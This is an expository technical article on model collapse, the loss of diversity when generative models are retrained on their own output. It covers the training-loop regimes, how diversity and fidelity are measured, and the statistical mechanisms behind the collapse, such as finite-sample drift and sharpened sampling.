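# Loss of diversity in generative models trained on their own output, and how data compressibility affects it

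## Training generative models on their own output

A generative model is a program that learns from examples, such as photographs or sentences, and produces new ones of the same kind. Since about 2023, researchers have studied what happens when they train each model in a series on the previous model's output. In many of these experiments, the output becomes less varied with each round as common examples replace unusual ones, and in some cases the images or sentences stop making sense.

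Outside the laboratory this can happen by accident, because developers gather much of their training data from the web, which contains more and more machine-made material. Chavda (2026), in the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, reported that one in ten of 10,000 webpages collected in July 2026 showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages published after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was over a third. This figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, about 10% to 15% of the total, which may not resemble the rest of the web. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, found output from several older image generators in LAION-5B, a large public dataset used to train newer ones. They also note that some developers choose to train on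 synthetic data because real data are scarce, as in medicine, or private.

### What a generative model learns

In a large collection of handwritten digits, some ways of drawing a 7 are common, and others, such as a 7 with a bar through the stem, are less common. Nearly all possible arrangements of pixels don't look like a digit at all. A probability distribution over images assigns high probability to common drawings, low probability to rare ones, and almost none to random static. Statisticians call the low-probability part of a distribution its tail.

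Nobody can write down the true distribution of handwritten digits, so a developer trains a generative model on a finite set of examples, adjusting its parameters until its distribution comes close to the one behind the examples. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) contrasts this with training a classifier, which has to learn only the boundary between a 7 and a 1, whereas a generative model has to capture everything that 7s can look like.

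Sampling means drawing new examples at random according to the learned probabilities. If barred 7s make up 2% of the model's distribution, they will make up about 2% of a large sample, but a small sample may contain none.

Most of the image experiments that bear on compressibility use diffusion models. To train one, a developer adds random noise to a real image in small steps until only static remains. A neural network learns to reverse these steps by estimating a slightly cleaner image from a partly noisy one. To generate an image, the program starts with pure static and applies the network repeatedly, so that rough shapes emerge first and details later. This typically takes many steps; the experiments on digits and animal photographs described below used 1,000. The output varies because different starting noise leads to a different image.

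A class label can control what kind of image the network generates. During training the network receives the label ("7", "cat") together with the noisy image, and so learns a separate distribution for each class. At generation time the user supplies the label, and each denoising step moves the image towards that class. Users can also strengthen the label's influence, a technique known as guidance. As Alemohammad and colleagues explain, this usually makes the samples look better but reduces their variety, because they concentrate around the most probable images. Picking out the best samples by hand has a similar effect. Researchers who study repeated training therefore have to state how they drew their samples, since strong guidance would reduce variety even in the first round.

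### The self-consuming loop

A self-consuming loop is a sequence of models in which each model after the first trains wholly or partly on samples from earlier ones. In the simplest form, each generation of the loop trains a model on a dataset Dₙ, then samples the next generation's training data, Dₙ₊₁, from that model. The first dataset, D₀, is the real data.

Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026), in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, ran this procedure on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. In each generation they trained a new diffusion model, drew 5,000 images of each digit from it, and used those 50,000 images as the whole training set for the next model, repeating this 100 times. They trained every model from scratch and used the real digits only for the first, so anything missing from one batch of samples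 could come back only by chance.

They ran the loop with class labels (label-guided retraining) and without them (unconditional retraining). With labels, a quota of 5,000 images per digit keeps each class from shrinking, even if the images within it become less varied. Without labels, the balance between classes can shift.

Because language models are expensive to train from scratch, many studies instead fine-tune them, continuing the training of an existing model on a new dataset. What the model learned beforehand then carries over into every round. Other feedback loops involve no retraining. In what Vats and colleagues call latent feedback, a diffusion model stays frozen while a feature extractor, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, processes its images, and those numbers steer the next batch. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same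 distinction for text. When a model repeatedly rewrites its own output, any change comes from the repeated rewriting, since the model's parameters stay fixed.

Loops also differ in what happens to the real data. Let Sₙ₊₁ stand for the samples from the newest model. The main arrangements are these:

| Regime | Next training set, Dₙ₊₁ | Real data in it |
|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | Sₙ₊₁ alone | None after the start |
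| Fixed real set | D₀ plus Sₙ₊₁ | The same examples every round |
| Fresh real data | New real examples plus Sₙ₊₁ | Different examples every round |
| Accumulation | D₀ plus all samples so far | The original set, as a shrinking share |
| Accumulation with subsampling | A random subset, of constant size, of everything so far | Fewer and fewer examples |

Alemohammad and colleagues defined a fully synthetic loop, a loop that also uses a fixed set of real data, and a loop that adds fresh real data each round. The synthetic data may come from several earlier models as well as the latest. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared full replacement with accumulation, both with and without subsampling. If data accumulate and every new batch is as large as the original dataset, real examples make up a tenth of the pool after nine rounds and a hundredth after 99, though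 all of them remain in it. Subsampling reflects a limit on computing power, because the pool keeps growing but each model can train on only a limited amount of it.

Other mixtures are possible. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, tried one in which each new dataset kept 90% of the old one and took the other 10% from new samples, and another that grew every round by a mixture of synthetic and fresh real data. A single formula covers many of these cases. The distribution behind the next dataset is

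pₙ₊₁ = α · (the new model's distribution) + β · pₙ + γ · p₀,

where pₙ is the distribution behind the current dataset, p₀ is the original one, and the three weights sum to 1. Full replacement sets α to 1. A positive γ brings in data from the original distribution, and a positive β carries over some of what the last model trained on.

Full replacement is the easiest regime to analyse but the least realistic. Kazdan and colleagues object that nobody deletes the internet and regenerates it after each new model. Briesch and colleagues deliberately use it as an extreme case because it produces the largest changes between generations. The retraining experiments of Vats and colleagues also use full replacement, so they are informative about how variety disappears when nothing replenishes it, but much less informative about how quickly it would disappear from a dataset that still held real images.

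### How "model collapse" got its name

Several groups studied the question in 2023. Briesch and colleagues credit Martínez and colleagues with the first study of the loop in diffusion models. Alemohammad and colleagues coined the term "Model Autophagy Disorder", by analogy with mad cow disease, but "model collapse" became the usual name. It reached a wide audience in July 2024, when the journal *Nature* published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024).

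They define model collapse as a degenerative process in which data produced by one generation of models pollute the training set of the next. In early collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that barely resembles the original, often with much less variance. They observed this process in Gaussian mixtures, variational autoencoders and a language model. A Gaussian mixture describes data as a sum of several bell curves. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a short code and learns to turn codes back into images, so that a random code yields a new image. A language model produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to its probability given the preceding text.

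The variational autoencoder was trained on MNIST digits. Vats and colleagues report that the classes blurred together within a few rounds, until the digits were nearly featureless.

For text, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and fine-tuned the next model on the continuations. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts real text. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. It rose again in the rounds on generated text, but Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Position* that it levelled off between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's perplexity.

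Later models produced more of the sequences to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Given a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The sampling method may have contributed to the drift towards likely text. The team used beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations and drops the rest, so each new dataset leaned towards typical sentences even before errors accumulated.

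Shumailov and colleagues attribute the process to three errors that compound over the generations, and they consider finite sampling the main one. Suppose one handwritten 7 in 10,000 has an unusual flourish, and the next model trains on 5,000 sampled 7s. The expected number with the flourish is one half, and there is about a 61% chance that none have it, which would leave the next model no example to learn it from. This error would vanish with infinitely many samples.

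Functional expressivity error comes from limited model capacity and would remain even with unlimited data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data in two separate clusters will put probability in the empty gap between them, however many examples there are. Functional approximation error comes from imperfect training, where the learning procedure gets something wrong that the model could in principle get right. The optimisation method may favour some solutions over others, or the quantity it minimises may be a poor substitute for the real goal.

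The mathematical results in the *Nature* article assume full replacement. The article first misprinted this condition as α = γ = 0, which would have excluded the new model's samples. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues changed it to β = γ = 0 in *Author Correction* (2025). Later work disputes how general the result is. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that new data are more likely to be added to old data than to replace them. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on conditions unlike those in which companies train large models.

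Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 publications, including any rise in error on real data, error that grows without bound, variance that shrinks to zero, and the loss of rare examples. One team may therefore call it collapse when error rises and then levels off, while another calls the same result stable. It is safer to say which property a model loses. Diversity is how much of the variety in the real data the samples cover, both between and within classes. Fidelity is how closely individual samples resemble real examples, whatever their variety. Researchers measure the two separately. A model that draws the same neat 7 every time, for example, has high fidelity but almost no diversity.

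### Does the kind of data matter?

Much of the research has looked for causes in the models and how they are trained. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists factors that earlier studies found to affect stability, none of which concerns what the data depict: the quality of the first model, the proportion of real data that remains, and how the size of the training sample changes over time.

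Vats and colleagues propose that the loss of diversity depends heavily on how compressible the training data is. A dataset is compressible to the extent that it can be described with fewer bits or dimensions than its raw form uses. MNIST digits are highly compressible because most of the 784 pixels in each image are plain background around a few strokes. As a less compressible case, they used ImageNet-5, which contains colour photographs of cats, terriers, insects, monkeys and wading birds at 128 by 128 pixels.

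Under label-guided retraining, the models failed differently on the two datasets. The digits stayed recognisable but came to repeat a few typical ways of drawing each one. The photographs lost most of their animal features within five rounds and drifted towards textures and blobs of colour. Vats and colleagues conclude that compressibility is the main influence on when and how the models fail.

The digits contracted quickly towards their templates but stayed recognisable for longer than the photographs. Whether compressible data collapse faster therefore depends on whether collapse means losing variety or becoming unrecognisable. The two datasets also differ in colour, resolution and subject, so the comparison does not establish whether compressibility itself determines how fast variety disappears and what is lost first.

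## How loss of diversity and of semantic detail is measured

Comparing the digits with the photographs requires separate measures of variety and recognisability. Suppose a loop starts from 50,000 images of handwritten digits, 5,000 of each. After ten rounds, the 4s might have disappeared, or all ten digits might remain but with every 7 drawn the same way. The images might instead be as varied as ever but no longer look like digits, or the newest model might reproduce images from its own training set instead of drawing new ones.

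Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a model that copied each training image exactly once would lose no variety in that round.

### Model collapse and mode collapse

Researchers have used "model collapse" for nearly all of these outcomes. The eight definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues found in the literature differ in how closely they relate to diversity:

| | What "model collapse" means | Bearing on diversity |
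|---|---|---|
| 1 | A catastrophic rise in error on real data | Indirect |
| 2 | Any rise in that error | Indirect |
| 3 | Error that grows without bound | Indirect |
| 4 | Variance that shrinks towards zero | Direct |
| 5 | A change in how error falls as training data grow | None in itself |
| 6 | Clusters of real data that vanish or blur together | Direct |
| 7 | Rare examples that vanish | Direct |
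| 8 | Samples unlike anything in the real data | None; it concerns fidelity |

The error-based definitions are indirect because a model does badly on real examples it no longer covers, but it can also do badly for other reasons. Digits that repeat a few templates have collapsed in the fourth sense, while photographs that turn into textures fit the sixth and eighth better. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) adds another definition to those in *Position*, under which a loop collapses if its estimated parameters are certain, in the limit, to end up at least some fixed distance from the true ones. The argument for this definition is that a developer trains one series of models and cares how that series turns out, whereas population risk averages over many.

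Mode collapse is an older term. A mode is a peak in a distribution, such as a common way of drawing a 7. Researchers first noticed mode collapse in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where a generator learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) describes generators that put most of their probability on a few modes and so produce only a few prototypes, each a meaningful image. This happens within one training run on real data, without the model training on its own output.

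To separate mode collapse from the loss caused by retraining on generated data, an experimenter can compare the first model's samples with the real data, and later models' samples with the first model's. Any variety missing from the first model's samples was lost in ordinary training. Retraining on generated data accounts for variety that disappears later, though mode collapse may contribute, since each round is another training run. Some authors also use "mode collapse" for the sixth definition in the table, which makes the term ambiguous.

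### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real data, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated data. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) introduced the two measures to distinguish poor sample quality from failure to cover the real data. If the real data form two equal clusters and a model reproduces only one, its precision is 1 and its recall is at most 0.5.

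An earlier precision and recall metric groups real and generated images into clusters and compares how many of each fall into every cluster. It is unreliable when a model packs many samples into a small region, as happens when images repeat a template. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) therefore replaced the clusters with nearest neighbours in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) applied their version to self-consuming loops.

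Precision and recall are computed from equal numbers of real and generated images. A network trained to classify photographs turns each image into a point in a feature space. A sphere is drawn around each real point, reaching its kth nearest real neighbour, usually with k = 3. Precision is the fraction of generated points that lie inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the fraction of real points that lie inside at least one sphere drawn in the same way around the generated points.

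In a small example with k = 1, six real 7s lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11, and the last two are barred. Each has its nearest neighbour at distance 1, so the real spheres cover −1 to 4 and 9 to 12. A model produces samples at 0.2, 0.8, 1.4, 2.0, 2.6 and 3.2. All six lie inside the real spheres, so precision is 1. The generated spheres cover −0.4 to 3.8, which includes the four plain 7s but not the barred ones, so recall is 4/6, or 0.67.

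If a meaningless sample at 7 replaces the one at 3.2, the new sample's nearest neighbour is 4.4 away, so its sphere stretches from 2.6 to 11.4 and covers both barred 7s. Precision falls to 0.83, but recall rises to 1 even though the model still can't draw a barred 7. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) lists this sensitivity to outliers among the method's faults, along with its failure to detect when two distributions are identical. It proposes density and coverage as replacements.

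Recall also doesn't measure frequency. If barred 7s fell from 2% of the samples to 0.2% but still covered the same region, recall would barely change, so it is a late indicator of a shrinking tail.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, tested six measures of diversity, including recall and coverage, on artificial data. All six failed to behave as they should in a test where the real data had two clusters and the model produced a single wide cloud over both. The size of the real dataset also affected every measure, in many cases even at around 10,000 examples. They conclude that no current measure can show whether a model is good in absolute terms. Comparing rounds of the same training loop is less demanding, as long as the number of samples and the feature network stay the same.

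### The Fréchet Inception Distance and drift

The most common single-number measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced. It uses features from Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs. For each set of images, the experimenter computes the average feature vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Treating both sets as multidimensional bell curves, the distance between them is

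FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is zero when the means and covariances match.

With a single feature, the FID formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. Models with different amounts of diversity can have the same FID. For example, if the real data has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, each of the following three models has an FID of 1. The first has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it has lost half the spread. The second has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, so its spread matches the real data. The third has mean 0 and standard deviation 3, so its samples are too varied.

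In practice too, models with similar FIDs can have different faults. Sajjadi and colleagues show two GANs trained on MNIST, with FIDs of 32 and 29. One produced realistic digits but omitted some, while the other produced all ten digits but of poor quality. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found nearly equal FIDs for two versions of a face generator, one producing good but less varied faces and the other mostly broken ones.

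FID can be zero for distributions that differ, because it compares only their means and covariances. For example, if half the data are at −1 and half at +1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation puts most of its samples between those two values, where the data have none.

FID also rises only slightly when a class that varies little to begin with loses that variation, which matters when comparing simple and complex data. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that an ImageNet generator had quite a good FID for lemons and broccoli despite very low recall. In the one-feature formula, a class with standard deviation 0.2 that shrinks to a single point adds 0.04, while a class with standard deviation 2 that loses half its spread adds 1.

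Vats and colleagues also computed FID, using features from a classifier trained on MNIST for digits and from Inception-v3 for photographs. Inception-v3 suits photographs because it was trained on them, but the two sets of FID values have no common scale, so a larger FID for the photographs would not show that they had lost more variety.

FID is also an unreliable stand-in for human judgement of realism. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, collected 207,000 judgements from more than 1,000 people of whether an image was real or generated. Across 41 models, no existing measure correlated strongly with how often people were fooled. Diffusion models were generally the most convincing, yet GANs often had better FIDs. Much of the mismatch came from Inception-v3, and using features from a newer network, DINOv2, brought the scores into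 line with the human results.

In a training loop, FID can measure how far the output has moved as well as its quality. Vats and colleagues compute it between each generation and the one before (FIDₙ,ₙ₋₁), which they call local drift, and between each generation and the original data (FIDₙ,₀), which they call cumulative drift. If both are changing steeply, they call the phase an active transient. If one has levelled off and the other is still changing slowly, they call it a slow transient. They treat the loop as stationary only when both are flat.

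Local and cumulative drift must both be plotted because FID is a squared distance, which makes small steps look even smaller. Suppose the mean moves by 0.1 in the same direction every round while the spread stays fixed. Local drift, measured between consecutive rounds, is 0.01 each time, which would look like no change on a graph. After 100 rounds the mean has moved by 10, and cumulative drift, measured from the start, is 100.

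That example also shows why rising cumulative drift is poor evidence of shrinking variety. Shumailov and colleagues proved that repeatedly fitting a new bell curve to samples from the previous one makes the expected squared distance from the original grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues split that distance into the two terms of the FID formula and traced the growth to the mean, which moves away from its starting value. The variance does shrink, but losing all of it could add only a limited amount to the distance.

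Researchers disagree about whether error that rises and then levels off counts as collapse. When Alemohammad and colleagues retrained a face generator on a mixture of real and accumulated synthetic images, FID doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, which they called collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues interpreted the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because they used the word to mean error that never stops growing.

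### Spread within a class, and copies

Intra-class spread is a more direct measure of whether all the 7s are becoming alike. For each class, the experimenter finds the average point in feature space and the root-mean-square distance of the samples from it. The spread of the whole set is the average over the C classes:

σ_intra = (1/C) Σ_c √(mean of ‖x − μ_c‖² over the samples x in class c).

If the 1s lie at −1 and +1 on a line and the 7s at −3 and +3, the two class spreads are 1 and 3, and their average, σ_intra, is 2. If the 7s shrank to a point while the 1s spread out to −4 and +4, σ_intra would still be 2. Because the average can conceal a loss in this way, it helps to look at each class separately.

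Spread also does not detect repetition around several templates. Suppose a model draws 5,000 different 7s, and a later model draws 2,500 copies of one 7 at −3 and 2,500 copies of another at +3. The class spread is now 3, which may be no smaller than before, even though only two distinct images remain.

In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly retrained diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using full replacement, in which each new model trains only on the previous model's output. The samples gathered into many tight clusters, but the overall region they occupied stayed fairly stable, so variance was a weak indicator of the clustering. Entropy, which they estimated from the distance between each image and its nearest neighbour, fell sharply.

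They also measured copying with a generalisation score, which is the average distance from each generated image to the nearest image in the model's training set. If two of three samples are exact copies and the third is 3 units from its nearest training image, the score is 1. The score fell almost exponentially over the rounds, and more slowly when the training set was larger. With only 1,024 images, the first model was already copying. The entropy of the training set correlated strongly (0.91) with the logarithm of the score.

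After the first round, any training images that the model copies are the previous model's output, not real photographs. A falling score, which means that generated images are closer to their nearest training images, doesn't prove copying. If all the training images move closer together, a new image will be closer to one of them even if the model has memorised nothing. Stein and colleagues found that none of the measures proposed for detecting memorisation could distinguish it from shrinking modes or underfitting. A safer check is to compare samples with their nearest training images by eye, as Shi and colleagues also did.

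### Two ways of counting dimensions

The remaining two measures describe the shape of the data. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which data vary close to a given point. Levina and Bickel's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* estimates it from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the point. Doubling the radius takes in about twice as many neighbours on a line, four times as many on a flat sheet, and 2ᵐ times as many in m dimensions.

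Let Tⱼ be the distance from a point to its jth nearest neighbour. The estimate at that point is

m̂ = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σⱼ ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k − 1.

For k = 10, the estimated dimension m̂ is about 1.1 if the neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3, ..., 10, as on a line, and about 2.3 if they are at √1, √2, √3, ..., √10, as on a sheet. Levina and Bickel average the estimates over all points and over k from 10 to 20. They obtained 4.3 for 698 pictures of an artificial face, each 64 by 64 pixels, in which only the lighting and the vertical and horizontal orientation of the face varied.

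The estimated intrinsic dimension of a dataset depends on the scale at which it is measured. A line with a little noise around it looks one-dimensional from a distance and two-dimensional close up. Using a small number of neighbours, k, keeps the estimate local but makes it erratic. A large k makes it more stable but, as *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) explains, also lets curvature and changes in density further away affect it. In high dimensions the estimate tends to be too low because few points have close neighbours.

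The dimension estimate also depends on how the local estimates are averaged. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) notes that the global maximum-likelihood estimate is the harmonic mean of the local ones, whereas Levina and Bickel used the arithmetic mean, as did Vats and colleagues. For two points with local estimates of 2 and 6, the arithmetic mean is 4 and the harmonic mean is 3.

The participation ratio describes the dataset as a whole. From the covariance matrix one obtains the variances λ along its principal directions, which are at right angles to one another, and computes

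PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

For four equal variances (1, 1, 1, 1), the ratio is 16/4 = 4. For variances (10, 1, 1, 1), it is 169/103, or about 1.6, because one direction has most of the variance. Lowering one of the four equal variances to 0.5 reduces the ratio to about 3.8. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) calls the ratio a "softer" count than the number of directions with non-zero variance, which would still be 4.

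Fine detail hardly affects the participation ratio. If data has two directions with variance 10 each and ten with variance 0.1 each, the ratio is 2.2. Removing the ten small directions lowers it only to 2.0, although whatever they encoded is lost.

Intrinsic dimension and participation ratio can differ for the same data. Points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, since the only way to move from any point is along the curve, but a participation ratio of 2. For an elongated cloud, the participation ratio can be the lower of the two. Levina and Bickel simulated five variables with the same correlation between every pair, and their estimate of intrinsic dimension stayed near 5 until the correlation was very close to 1. The participation ratio for such data is 2.5 at a correlation of only 0.5.

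Participation ratio and intrinsic dimension are also insensitive to size. If every image moves to a hundredth of its former distance from the centre, the ratios between distances and between variances stay the same, and so do both measures. Vats and colleagues therefore read them alongside intra-class spread and name each combination of rises and falls. When all three fall, they call this coherent contraction. When spread and participation ratio fall but intrinsic dimension rises, they call it wrinkled contraction, picturing a surface that shrinks overall while developing small folds.

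### Difficult cases

A set made up of one image from each of ten classes, each copied 5,000 times, has no diversity within classes, but its class balance is perfect. Its Inception Score, an older measure that is high when a classifier labels each image confidently and the labels are evenly spread, would also be perfect. So would its precision, if the ten images are realistic.

If each of ten classes collapsed to a single point, the participation ratio of the pooled data could still be as high as 9, because ten points can spread equally in nine directions. All of the variance would be between classes. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) computes the ratio separately within groups, between groups and for the pooled data, which would reveal the lack of variation within classes. The pooled ratio is not generally the sum of the other two.

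FID may also be misleadingly small. If two equally large classes are centred at −3 and +3 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1, the total variance is 9 + 1 = 10. If each class then shrinks to its centre, the total variance falls to 9, and FID is only (√10 − 3)², or about 0.03. Variance lost in directions along which the classes don't differ would count in full.

Intra-class spread, by contrast, is zero. Recall is also zero unless a real image exactly matches one of the ten, because the sphere around each generated image has a radius of zero. The intrinsic dimension is undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero.

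Pure noise images produce the opposite pattern. If each of an image's 784 pixels varies independently and by the same amount, the participation ratio in pixel space is close to 784. Spread and estimated intrinsic dimension are also high, although none of the images shows anything recognisable. These values could be quite different in a classifier's feature space, because the network may map all noise images to nearly the same point. In both spaces, a count of dimensions does not indicate whether the images are recognisable.

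FID and precision would detect the noise, but only as a mismatch with the real data. Semantic detail is harder to measure. A classifier can check whether an image is still recognisable as a cat, but if it must choose among five animals, it will also assign one of them to a blob of colour. The classifier also can't determine whether the image still shows a particular cat's markings and pose. Vats and colleagues use grids of sample images to illustrate what survives, so their account of lost animal features relies partly on visual inspection.

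In a final example, the standard deviation of a single feature starts at 4 and halves every round, while the mean stays fixed. Local drift is 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.06 over the first four rounds and approaches zero. Cumulative drift is 4, 9, 12.25 and 14.06 over the same rounds and approaches 16, the entire original variance. Local drift alone would correctly suggest that the loop is becoming stable, but it would not show that the feature is collapsing to a single point.

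With real images, a loop that has settled on ten neat digits could produce the same two flat curves as one that has settled on coloured textures. Precision against the original data would distinguish them, because only the digits still lie among real examples.

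## Why repeated sampling and refitting favours typical examples

A loop can end on ten neat digits only if the other ways of drawing each digit disappear. Some disappear by chance, because a finite sample leaves them out. Others disappear because developers often sharpen the sampling, which makes common images even more common, or because the network has begun to copy its training images. These processes run at very different speeds, and only sharpened sampling systematically favours common forms over rare ones.

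### Finite sampling and genetic drift

The simplest model of the loop replaces the neural network with a list of probabilities, one for each category of image, such as "7 with a bar". In each round, a program draws N images at random according to the current probabilities, and the frequencies in that sample become the next round's probabilities. If barred 7s have a probability of 2% but make up 1.9% of the sample, their probability in the next round is 1.9%.

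*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) shows that this process is exactly the Wright–Fisher model from population genetics. The model describes a population of fixed size in which each generation is a random sample of the one before, and no gene variant has an advantage. Variants still spread or die out by chance, which geneticists call genetic drift. Gilestro compares this to rare surnames vanishing from small villages.

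Geneticists measure diversity in this model by the chance H that two random draws belong to different categories:

H = 1 − Σ pᵢ².

Two templates at 60:40 give 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. Drawing two images from the refitted frequencies amounts to picking two members of the last sample, with replacement. With probability 1/N, both picks land on the same member, so they can't differ. Otherwise they are separate draws from the old frequencies, and they differ with probability H. On average, then, H shrinks by the factor 1 − 1/N in each round:

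E[Hₜ] = H₀ (1 − 1/N)ᵗ.

H therefore halves in about 0.69 × N rounds. That is 693 rounds with 1,000 samples per round, and nearly 35,000 rounds with 50,000.

Sampling alone cannot explain the loss of diversity that Vats and colleagues found in either digits or photographs. Their loop on digits used an N of 5,000 for each digit, which gives H a half-life of about 3,500 rounds. Chance alone would therefore leave 98% of the original H after 100 rounds, but the digits had become repetitive by then. The photographs lost most of their content within five rounds, while sampling 5,000 images per class would remove only about 0.1% of H in that time.

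Rare categories disappear much sooner. A category with probability 1/1,000 is missing from 1,000 draws with probability (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%. Its frequency is then zero, so in this model it can't return. If it survives the first round, it can still disappear later. With 1,000 draws in every round, the chance that it has disappeared is 53% after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten.

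These losses barely change H. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 unusual forms, each with probability 1/10,000, and every round draws 10,000 samples. After ten rounds, about 840 of the 1,000 forms would be gone, but H would have fallen by only 0.1%. Finite sampling can therefore remove rare examples early in a loop, even though it takes thousands of rounds to make the common ones alike.

Drift also does not favour common forms, because the expected frequency of every category stays the same from round to round. If two templates start at 60:40 and the loop runs long enough, the larger one takes over completely in 60% of runs and the smaller one in 40%. *Context Collapse* (2026) makes the general point that the distribution reached after several rounds is itself a random variable. Two runs that start from the same real data can therefore end with different dominant forms.

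### Refitting a bell curve

Many features of an image, such as the slant of a 7, vary continuously. Suppose a program draws n values of one feature, fits a bell curve to them by computing their mean and variance, and draws the next n values from that curve. Each new mean differs from the previous one by a random amount, typically σ/√n, where σ is the current standard deviation, so the mean wanders over many rounds.

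If the program computes the variance by dividing by n, the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round, just as H is. Dividing by n − 1, the usual correction, keeps the average over many runs constant, but only because a few runs with growing variance offset many with shrinking variance. In a single run, the variance still approaches zero.

If the program divides by n when estimating the variance, the expected variance and the expected squared displacement of the mean always sum to the original variance. With 100 samples per round, 37% of the variance remains on average after 100 rounds, and the mean has typically moved by 0.8 of the original standard deviation. With 5,000 samples, the figures are 98% and 0.14.

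*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* (ICML 2026) proves that drift of the mean and shrinking of the variance contribute equally to the total loss of information. It also proves that estimating the variance, rather than knowing it in advance, doubles the rate of degradation.

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much information is lost when one distribution stands in for another. After one refit to n samples, the errors in the mean and the variance each add about 1/(2n) to it, which is where the factor of two comes from. With 5,000 samples, the total is about 0.0002 per round. According to the ICML paper, no other way of estimating the curve can fundamentally improve on this rate, and experiments on variational autoencoders, diffusion models and the language model GPT-2 agree with the theory.

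Schaeffer and colleagues attributed the growth of error to the mean because they measured error as squared distance. Lost variance has only a limited effect on squared distance, whereas information loss keeps growing as the curve narrows, so the two results are compatible.

These calculations assume that the errors in different rounds are independent and partly cancel. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* analyses what happens when they don't, using an estimator that adds a bias of 1/√n to the mean in the same direction every round, where n is the sample size. With a standard deviation of 1 and 10,000 samples per round, random errors move the mean by about 0.1 in 100 rounds, whereas the biases add up to 1. Keeping the total displacement finite then requires the sample size to grow faster than the square of the number of rounds, whereas without the bias it only has to grow somewhat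 faster than in proportion to the number of rounds.

Vats and colleagues kept the random seeds fixed across generations. If this meant that every round started from the same noise images, the sampling errors would have recurred instead of cancelling. In the bell-curve model with 5,000 samples, reusing the same noise multiplies the variance by the same factor each round, typically about 2% above or below 1. This compounds to a roughly sevenfold rise or fall over 100 rounds, but only about 10% over five. Fixed seeds might therefore have contributed to what happened to the digits, but they are a poor explanation for the photographs.

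### Sharpened sampling

Developers often sample from a sharpened version of the learned distribution. The simplest method raises every probability to a power β greater than 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1. If β is 1.1, two templates at 60:40 become 61:39, a change nobody would notice in a grid of samples. But the next model learns 61:39 as the true proportions, and sampling sharpens them again.

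The ratio between the two templates starts at 1.5 and rises to the power 1.1 in each round, so after t rounds it is 1.5 to the power 1.1ᵗ. The table compares this with drift alone, for 5,000 samples per round:

| Rounds | Larger template's share, sharpened with β = 1.1 | Larger template's share, drift alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 74% | 60%, give or take 2 points |
| 20 | 94% | 60%, give or take 3 points |
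| 30 | 99.9% | 60%, give or take 4 points |

Unlike drift, sharpening makes the same template dominate every time, unless the templates start out almost equally common. A larger sample doesn't slow sharpening, because sampling error doesn't cause it. In the bell-curve model, sharpening divides the variance by β in each round. With β = 1.1, 39% of the variance is left after ten rounds and 15% after 20, whatever the sample size.

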